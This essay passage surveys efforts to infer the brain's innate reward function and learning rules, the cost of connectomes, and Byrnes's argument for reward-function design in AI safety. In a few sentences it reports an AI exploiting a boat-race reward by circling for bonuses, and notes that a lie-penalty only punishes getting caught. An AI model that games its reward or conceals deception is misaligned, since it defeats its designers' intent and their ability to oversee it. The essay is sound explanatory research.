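*NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests using those prediction errors to calculate the reward. Rearranging the temporal-difference formula gives

r = δ − γV(next) + V(now)

We could solve for r if we could measure δ and knew the animal's forecasts V, but without the forecasts, the same errors can fit different rewards. Suppose a young mouse enters the middle of our corridor from the far end for the first time, and its dopamine neurons signal an error of 4.5. If it expected nothing from either place, r is 4.5, and the mouse has an innate reward for getting closer to the burrow. But if it was born expecting 5 from the middle, r is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5, which is zero, and only the burrow is rewarding. In both cases, the mouse would then have an error of 5 on reaching the burrow, and the errors would continue to match as it learned. Even with perfect recordings, we couldn't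 tell whether evolution supplied a reward or an expectation, though the genome would have to contain the information either way.

Real dopamine signals are also more complicated, since they differ between neurons and depend on the animal's internal state. The best results so far come from songbirds. A young bird memorises the song of an adult tutor and practises until its own song is similar. Its dopamine neurons signal whether its song sounds better or worse than expected. The evaluation comes from areas of the forebrain that help to learn the tutor's song. The innate part might be roughly

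```
reward = similarity(own_song, tutor_song)
```

although `similarity` could be a long function. The tutor's song is not part of the innate program, because the bird has to learn it.

Scientists could guess the songbird's objective by listening to it practise. Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, wanted a method for circuits whose purpose nobody can guess. They treat each neuron as an agent that chooses whether to fire. Together the neurons maximise a shared reward, minus a cost for the information that each neuron's firing carries about its inputs. If the network has no outside input and the cost per unit of information is 1, the reward for a pattern of firing is

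r = n × Σ log [p(neuron's state | the other neurons) / p(neuron's state)] + a constant

where n is the number of neurons. Suppose there are two neurons, each of which fires half the time, and they are in the same state 80% of the time. The formula gives 1.88 when they agree and −3.67 when they disagree, so we would infer that agreement is the goal.

The formula also yields a reward if the neurons agree for some other reason, such as a wiring accident. Chalk and colleagues therefore propose checking whether the inferred reward predicts how the network will adapt to a change, such as the loss of a cell.

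They tested the method on simulated networks, where they knew the right answer:

| Neurons | Reward used to train the network | What the method recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Fire exactly 2 spikes for one input and 6 for the other | The rule, with no assumption about its form |
| 7 | Signal whether at least 4 of 7 pixels are on | The threshold of 4 pixels |
| 12 | Have exactly 4 neighbouring neurons active | Over 90% of the variation in reward, assuming that few patterns earn any |

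With eight neurons and two possible inputs, the inferred reward is a table of 512 numbers. The researchers found the short rule only after grouping similar numbers. If a real circuit had a compact objective, we might recover it as an enormous table and still have to discover the program that generates it.

The table doubles in size with each extra neuron, so 100 neurons would have about 10³⁰ possible patterns. For larger networks, researchers must assume something about the form of the reward. For the ring of 12 neurons, three assumptions fit reasonably well, but one failed to predict what happened when the penalty on information increased. The method also assumes that the neurons share one reward and that each has adapted perfectly to the others, and neither may be true of real circuits.

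### Inferring how synapses learn

A circuit's objective might be easier to find from changes in its synapses than from its activity. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) proposes guessing a loss function, calculating the synaptic changes that would reduce it fastest, and comparing them with the changes in a realistic model of the synapses. If they match, the guess is probably close. Beniaguev describes this as future work and acknowledges that neurons might not follow a gradient.

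Oja's rule shows that several guesses could match. In the earlier example, its first update from the weights (0.6, 0.8) was (0.384, −0.288). The function f, found by doubling one weight's change, would give (0.768, −0.288). On a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, this update scores 0.96 against Oja's. Another function, the variance of the output divided by the squared length of the weights, scores 1.00. The neuron should learn the same thing under both functions, so confusing them might not matter much, but a high score doesn't show that a guess is the only good one.

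Other researchers infer the learning rule without guessing an objective. In 2024, Yash Mehta and colleagues modelled the change in a synapse's strength as a sum of terms involving its input, its neuron's output and its current strength, then adjusted the terms to fit neural activity or behaviour. The method recovered Oja's rule from simulated data. When they applied it to fruit flies learning which odours led to reward, the fitted rule included active forgetting. Because the experimenters chose the reward, the rule helps explain how flies learn from it, but not why they find it rewarding.

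### Short models of how people and animals learn

*Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) also looks for a compact description of human learning. Participants inspected 100 phones from an imaginary factory. After seeing whether each phone worked, they estimated the chance that the next one would. The true chance drifted during the task, and accurate estimates earned a small bonus. A program then searched for an equation with as few terms as possible that predicted how the estimates changed.

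The standard equation, the *Rescorla–Wagner model*, is

change in Q = α(r − Q)

where Q is the estimate, r is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a broken one, and α is the learning rate. In the first study, which had 455 participants, the search found

change in Q = 0.11r − 0.24Q²

If someone's estimate is 0.2, the new equation raises it by 0.10 when they see a working phone. If their estimate is 0.9, a working phone lowers it by 0.08, which can't happen in the Rescorla–Wagner model. If every phone worked, the estimate would settle at about 0.68 instead of 1.

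A second study of 177 people produced the same equation with slightly different numbers. The equations explained about 20% of the variation in how estimates changed, while Rescorla–Wagner explained 14% in the first study and 17% in the second. People with high estimates tended to lower them after seeing a working phone. Some of this may have been random error, since an unusually high answer is likely to be followed by a lower one. LaFollette and colleagues then put the equation into models of more complicated tasks, and the modified models predicted behaviour better than the originals in eight of nine published datasets.

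Any such rule that updates only one quantity follows the slope of some function. For this rule the function is 0.08Q³ − 0.11rQ, so the researchers have in a sense recovered a one-line loss function. But the rule leaves about 80% of the variation unexplained, and the search could combine only terms the researchers had supplied.

Small neural networks can describe learning without a list of terms. In 2025, Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted networks with one to four units to the choices of individual people and animals in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted choices better than standard models, and about as well as much larger networks. A two-unit network typically has around 40 adjustable numbers, depending on its inputs, but carries only two numbers from one trial to the next. Behaviour in these tasks may therefore depend on a very small memory.

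The same year, Pablo Samuel Castro and colleagues had a language model write and improve Python programs that predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies. For each species, the best programs did better than the best existing models, and people could read the programs as theories of how each species learns.

All three studies recovered learning rules, not innate drives. In each task, the experimenters decided what counted as a reward and supplied it to the model. As with Disco103, the length of such a rule doesn't depend on how many drives there are. The tasks were also designed to be simple, so a short program for someone choosing between two buttons is weak evidence of how long a program for learning a language would be.

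### Goals that people invent

People also set their own goals, and some of these have short programs. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, put people in a simulated child's bedroom and asked them to invent games for one player. They collected 98 games and translated each into a program that watches someone play and calculates a score. A simple game might look like this:

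```
for each throw:
    if object is a ball and it lands in the bin: score += 1
```

The programs shared many parts. Davidson and colleagues found 126 structures, such as holding an object or throwing it until it lands somewhere. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of uses, while 63 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense. Some games involved throwing blocks, but none involved stacking balls.

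Davidson and colleagues then wrote a program that invented new games by recombining parts of existing ones. Human judges could not tell its games from people's when the two were of similar kinds, but they rated its more unusual games lower. So a fairly small set of parts can generate many different goals, though the simulated room supplied the detectors for balls, bins and throws.

None of these games is part of the innate objective. If we watched someone throw balls into a bin all afternoon, inverse reinforcement learning might recover the scoring rule but not the drives that led them to play.

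## What a compact objective would imply for reverse-engineering the brain

If researchers recovered the innate objective and it took a few thousand lines of code or fewer, they could read all of it and still not know how an adult brain recognises a balloon or chooses its next word. Lillicrap and Kording think people may never describe those abilities compactly, so they want neuroscientists to concentrate on the shorter program that produces them.

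### The argument for studying how the brain learns

Their argument has four premises:

1. A network trained on a complicated task has no short description that still performs the task, because the world it learned from has no short description.
2. The code that builds and trains the network is short.
3. People can only understand what they can describe compactly.
4. Brains are like trained networks in these respects, because experience changes their connections.

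If all four hold, neuroscientists should ask how the brain "learns to work". They could keep their current methods but look for different things. People who map connections would look for repeated patterns that genes probably specify, and worry less about which neuron connects to which. People who record neural activity would ask which loss function could have produced it.

People can also change more with the training code than with the weights alone. Someone with only the weights of a photograph classifier could label photographs but would struggle to do much else. With the code, they could train a new network to recognise sounds.

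Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the difference between simple and complicated tasks with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, though people have long tried to put its strategy into books. Beyond the few most useful rules, many more always matter. Even if we count only reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 choices for each, Go has 10¹⁶⁰⁰ possible games. A hint that ruled out half of them would hardly help, because singling out one game would take about 5,300 such hints.

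### Where trained networks have short descriptions

A game isn't necessarily hard to summarise just because it can play out in many ways. In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Adding objects can make the number of possible games as large as we like, but the winning strategy is always to leave heaps whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of ones in every column. From heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), the winning move is to take two from the heap of 3.

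A short program could also play Go perfectly by trying every continuation to the end of the game, but it would take far too long to run. AlphaZero's weights have a short description in the strict sense, because the training code would reproduce them from the rules of Go if it used the same random numbers. But nobody has a short description that a person could use to play well.

So the complexity of the world is a better explanation for why balloons are hard to summarise than for why Go is. A brain has to store the fact that clowns carry balloons, because no amount of calculation would reveal it. Go is hard to summarise because the consequences of its simple rules are hard to work out. Some of what the cortex does might have a compact description that researchers haven't found yet.

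Researchers have found a few such descriptions in artificial networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network turned each number into a rotation and combined the rotations, a method that fits in a few lines of trigonometry.

Large language models are harder to reverse-engineer, but not completely opaque. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas and then one of Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with California's, the model answered "Sacramento". They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of their connections fixed at zero.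 The circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality.

These results weaken the first premise. A trained network can use a method that people can describe briefly, such as finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital. But a complete account of the network would also have to include every fact the method uses, such as which city is in which state. We may therefore be able to summarise a trained network's general methods but not the facts it has learned.

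The third premise also seems too strict. Anatomists understand the human body fairly well, although describing it takes thousands of pages. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people might find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description. If the innate objective were a list of hundreds of drives, understanding it might be more like learning anatomy than learning an equation.

### Circuits that people already understand

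Some brain circuits have short descriptions because they do simple jobs. In *Reverse engineering neural circuits; success stories from computational neuroscience*, Mitchell discusses several with the neuroscientist Timothy Behrens, including the song-learning circuit in zebra finches and the grid cells that help rodents track their position.

Another of Behrens's examples is the *ring attractor*, a circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing. Each neuron in the ring stands for a direction. Neurons for similar directions excite one another, and neurons for opposite directions inhibit one another, so only one patch of the ring can stay active at a time. When the fly turns, other neurons push the active patch round the ring. In a simple model, the strength of the connection between two neurons is the cosine of the angle between their directions, so it is 0.71 for directions 45° apart, 0 for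 directions 90° apart and −1 for opposite directions. This formula gives the strengths of all 256 possible connections in a ring of 16 neurons.

Behrens gives two reasons for the progress on such circuits. The circuits track only a few quantities, and their jobs are so essential that evolution may have hard-wired the solution. Lillicrap and Kording might agree. They mention the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when our head turns, and accept that people can model it well because that part of the world is simple.

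Some neuroscientists hope to summarise brain activity the way physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording are sceptical because atoms of a gas are interchangeable and past events soon stop affecting them, whereas each neuron may be unique and affected by events since birth. The comparison does work for the ring attractor, where a single angle summarises the activity of the whole ring. But flies still have to learn which landmarks go with which direction, and those pairings differ from place to place.

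The dispute is about how much of the brain is like the ring attractor. Mitchell and Behrens suspect that much more of the brain is like this than most people think, and that the success of language models has made learning look more important than it is. Behrens argues that even flexible behaviour benefits from innate ways of representing space and progress towards a goal. If he is right, the objective and the learning rule would leave out a large amount of innate architecture.

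### A laboratory with only half of the system

If a laboratory had the exact code for the human reward function but nothing that learns like a cortex, it could tell from the code what newborns find pleasant or painful. It could also connect the code to an ordinary reinforcement learner in a robot with suitable sensors, and the robot might learn to seek warmth and avoid damage.

But the robot could behave very differently from a person with the same rewards. For example, a simple temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding the lever that the salt-deprived rats approached. If Byrnes is right about thought assessors, parts of the reward code also depend on predictions based on learned concepts, so a line of code that rewards a friend's approval would do little in a machine that never developed a concept of friends.

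A different learner might also exploit the code. Chen and Macosko describe an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but found it could score more points by going in circles and collecting bonuses. Evolution tested our reward function only on brains like ours, in worlds like the ones our ancestors lived in. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggest that a good reward partly makes up for a particular learner's limits, so the same reward could suit another learner poorly.

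Suppose instead that the laboratory has a perfect copy of the brain's learning algorithm but no reward function. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* gives a similar example using MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns to predict how a game works and uses the predictions to plan. If its reward were always zero, Byrnes says, MuZero would produce random actions forever. A cortex-like learner might still learn a great deal by predicting what it sees and hears. It could correctly predict that a child was about to fall into a pond, but it would have no reason to intervene.

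The second laboratory could easily supply a reason, though not necessarily a human one. It could write `reward = change_in_bank_balance`, perhaps add a line for curiosity, and get a machine that was very good at making money. The first laboratory would need to invent a learner, which is probably a much bigger job. Even if the two laboratories worked together and built a suitable body, they would have something like a newborn, which would still need time to grow up.

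### Motives, disorders and individual people

A known objective would be most useful for predicting what members of a species have in common. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they migrate to eat grow according to temperature. As the climate has changed, the migration and the plants' growth have stopped coinciding. Someone who knew the caribou's innate rule could have predicted this without studying any individual animal. Migration may not depend on reward, but the same reasoning applies to an innate liking for sugar. If we know what the rule responds to, we can predict what people will do when shops are full of sweets.

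The predictions could be quite specific. Marblestone notes in Asterisk that when a songbird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses the error signals it uses when practicing. A listing of the bird's reward code would include that condition, and we would expect to find the same condition in other birds of the species.

The reward code might also explain some disorders. Marblestone suggests that addiction, depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder are partly failures of the brain's internal teaching signals. This only redescribes the disorders until someone identifies which signal has gone wrong, but addiction looks like a promising case to study. GLP-1 drugs, which doctors use for diabetes and obesity, have helped some people with addictions. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell groups in the steering subsystem have receptors for these drugs. If researchers knew which innate drive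 each group contributed to, they could better predict what else a drug would change.

The reward code would only partly explain other conditions. Chen and Macosko point out that the genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder seems to act mainly through neurons in the cortex and striatum, in the learning subsystem. The usual drugs target dopamine, serotonin and noradrenaline, which come from the steering subsystem. So the code might help explain why a treatment works without explaining why the person became ill.

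We could learn almost nothing about a particular person's memories or values from a compact innate objective. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, and presumably similar innate objectives, but one may become a priest and the other a stockbroker. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a diary to explain how much information a copy of a person would need. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style, but if we asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. A faithful emulation, which reproduced the causes of the brain's activity, would either retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. The innate objective contains even less information about the person than the diary does.

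### Research under different answers about length

If the innate objective is a single equation, researchers mainly need ideas and computers. They can test a candidate equation in artificial learners and compare the results with existing recordings. This requires few enough resources to be worth trying even if it will probably fail. The main difficulty is that very different objectives can fit the same recordings.

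If the objective is a list of hundreds of drives, researchers have to study them one by one. Chen and Macosko argue that researchers can't rely on principles shared between circuits in the steering subsystem, as they can in the cortex, and must characterise thousands of cell types. The mouse brain atlases already catalogue cell types, and NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* reports that more than 32 million cells were surveyed, but a cell's type doesn't reveal its function.

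Finding that out takes a lot of work even for one small region. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain's Mysterious "Blue Place" and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes a study of the locus coeruleus, a tiny part of the brainstem that releases noradrenaline. Researchers at the Allen Institute imaged almost 35,000 neurons and measured gene activity in nearly 400,000 cells. They found that neurons near the top send signals to the cortex and help with learning, while those near the bottom connect to the brainstem and spinal cord and affect whether a mouse engages with a task. Scientists had long thought that the region broadcast one signal to the whole brain. If 200 groups of cells each needed a $5 million project, the total would be $1 billion, and it could cost more if some groups contained several circuits.

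Marblestone thinks that mapping all the connections at once would be much more efficient. In the interview with Patel, he listed basic questions that a connectome, or complete wiring map, could help answer, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal there are and whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas in the same way as to visual ones. Fruit flies, whose wiring has been completely mapped, have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. If each kind followed a ten-line rule, the rules would take about 200 lines.

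Patel objected that a connectome is like the weights of a trained network. We know how language models learn because engineers wrote the code, not because anyone worked it out from the weights. Marblestone replied that researchers already have ideas about how the brain might learn, and a connectome would provide a huge number of constraints for choosing between them. That seems reasonable if the right idea is among them. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki doubts that the vocabulary of psychology and AI suits the brain at all, and wants researchers to start from the brain and develop new concepts. Marblestone would fund some such work too, but expects more from ideas borrowed from AI.

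His case is stronger for the steering subsystem, because genes specify more of its wiring. He would like to compare mammals with different social instincts and see which circuits differ. Fruit flies provide an early example. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that males and females share about 95% of their brain cells, and that differences in the other 5% might account for behaviours such as courtship and egg-laying. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports 289 neurons found only in males, 71 found only in females, and 138 that both sexes have in different forms. (These figures probably count types of neuron, since 5% of the male's 166,700 neurons would be more than 8,000.) About 90% of the male-only ones use one or both of two known genes, so researchers know where to start looking for the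 circuits behind male behaviour.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A wiring map shows where each connection goes but not how strong its signal is or how learning changes it, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female fly's connectome into a working model by adding assumptions. They estimated the strength of each connection from its number of synapses and gave every neuron the same electrical properties.

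When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread through several steps to a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, as real flies do when they taste something sweet. They tested the model's other predictions by activating neurons in living flies, and found some predictions right and some wrong. So a map can reveal an innate reaction, at least in outline, even when much of the detail is missing. But extending the mouthparts is a reflex, and researchers would need further experiments to find out what makes sugar rewarding.

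Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring function from structure is still unsolved. Recordings and a wiring map from the same animal would help, but few such datasets exist. Newer methods can also label the molecules at each synapse, which should narrow the possible functions.

### What the maps cost

The largest complete map so far is of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, published in September 2026. Imaging it took seven electron microscopes a year. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 420 times as many as the fly.

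Researchers have mapped only a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in comparable detail, which took more than 150 scientists over seven years. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports 200,000 neurons, 523 million synapses and 1.6 petabytes of data. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large, so mapping it would produce about 800 petabytes at the same rate.

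Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapts these estimates for one mouse from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity:

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the images | 5 years | $0.3 billion |
| Aligning them and tracing cells by computer | 2 years | $0.8 billion |
| Correcting the computer's mistakes by hand | 7–15 years | $7–21 billion |

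Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* puts Wellcome's projection for a mouse connectome at about $10 billion over 15 years. The cost per neuron gives a similar figure. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost has fallen from $16,500 in the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the mouse brain's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, though this may be too low because mouse neurons are larger and more complicated.

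Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that hopes to eliminate most of the manual work. Its method makes each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins, which works like a barcode. There are 262,144 combinations, far fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse, but the software only has to tell apart fibres that come close to each other. E11 also uses light microscopes, which Payne says can do the imaging for a tenth of the cost, and software that makes the tracing 10 to 100 times cheaper. If nobody had to correct anything by hand, the costs in the table would fall to between $38 million and $110 million, but Payne acknowledges that some corrections will always be necessary. In December 2024, he predicted a whole mouse connectome within five years.

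Marblestone hopes that the price will eventually fall to between $10 million and $30 million. A human brain is about 1,000 times larger than a mouse's, so it would cost $10–30 billion at the same rate. But he doesn't think researchers need all of it. The steering subsystem takes up less than a tenth of the human brain, which would bring the cost below $1–3 billion. He estimates that a whole mouse brain, a human steering subsystem and the brains of several other mammals would together cost between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. His organisation, Convergent Research, supports E11, so he isn't neutral.

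Current grants are much smaller. NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024) lists $3.3 million for a Harvard centre that plans to image ten cubic millimetres, a fiftieth of a mouse brain. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) reports a five-year, $19 million project to build a shared imaging centre, where researchers will also study shark eyes and single-celled organisms. Marblestone compares brain mapping to the Human Genome Project, which spent roughly $3 billion on the first genome. The price of sequencing a genome then fell about a million-fold in ten years, as companies competed to develop better methods. The price of brain mapping might fall in the same way, but each sample produces far more data.

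### Byrnes's case for a field of reward design

Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes worries about what happens if engineers reproduce the brain's learning algorithm first. A machine might need only a few simple drives, such as curiosity, to become highly capable, but it would need many more to have human-like social instincts and ethics. So engineers could build a powerful machine, like the second laboratory's, long before anyone understood what makes people care about one another.

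Byrnes says that such a machine's source code will have a "reward function slot", where programmers can put whatever they want. Nobody yet knows what to put there, and sensible-looking choices can go wrong. For example, a line of code meant to penalise the machine for lying can respond only to the lies it detects, so it actually penalises the machine for getting caught.

Byrnes therefore wants reward function design to become a research field. He has remarked that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers who draw on AI mostly study how rewards change the cortex and striatum, and rarely how the hypothalamus and brainstem compute them. One project would be to work out how human rewards lead to compassion. Another might be to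 study parental care, since researchers have found groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has become more hopeful about AI safety partly because a mother's instincts let a baby influence someone far more capable than itself.

A short human objective would be more useful to these engineers than a long one, because they could copy and test a few dozen lines fairly easily. If compassion depends on hundreds of interacting rules, a copy that left one out might behave badly. Byrnes's proposed circuit, for example, needed an extra condition to stop it from rewarding us when a bully frightens our friend.

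Some people hope to avoid the problem by inspecting a machine's learned goals. Byrnes supports this research but doubts that it will be enough, for reasons that partly match Lillicrap and Kording's. Some learned knowledge may be too hard to describe, such as the many small habits of a charismatic salesperson. The machine could also have millions of learned concepts to check, and they would keep changing as it learned. A company that kept stopping its machine to check them might lose to a less careful competitor. The reward code is easier to inspect because it is much shorter and its programmers know what each line is for, but they would still have to predict what a machine would learn from it.

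### Whether text already supplies the missing drives

Language models seem to avoid these difficulties. They can be polite, follow instructions sensibly and discuss other people's feelings, though nobody gave them hunger, shame or an innate liking for faces. Marblestone accepts that they show a machine can learn language without the social drives that help children learn it.

Byrnes replies that these models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. The people who wrote the text had human drives, so the models can copy the resulting behaviour without having the drives. He doesn't expect this to work for a brain-like machine, which would learn mainly by pursuing rewards. Developers now train language models with rewards too, and the more they do so, the more Byrnes's concerns apply to these models. But a future brain-like machine could start as a model trained on text, which would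 give it some human habits. Nobody knows how well those habits would survive a long period of learning from rewards.

In *Asterisk*, Marblestone concedes that if language models can reach general intelligence without a more brain-like design, Byrnes's theory will be of little use to AI safety. He also warns that even if we fully understood how the brain steers itself, we might not know how to steer something much more intelligent. The human reward function is also an imperfect model, since people who have it can be cruel as well as kind.

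There may also not be enough time. Marblestone told Patel that his mapping projects would have little practical use if AI transformed science within the next few years. He guessed that this would more likely take about ten years, which would leave time to compare the steering subsystems of several species. Payne's target for the first mouse is the end of 2029.
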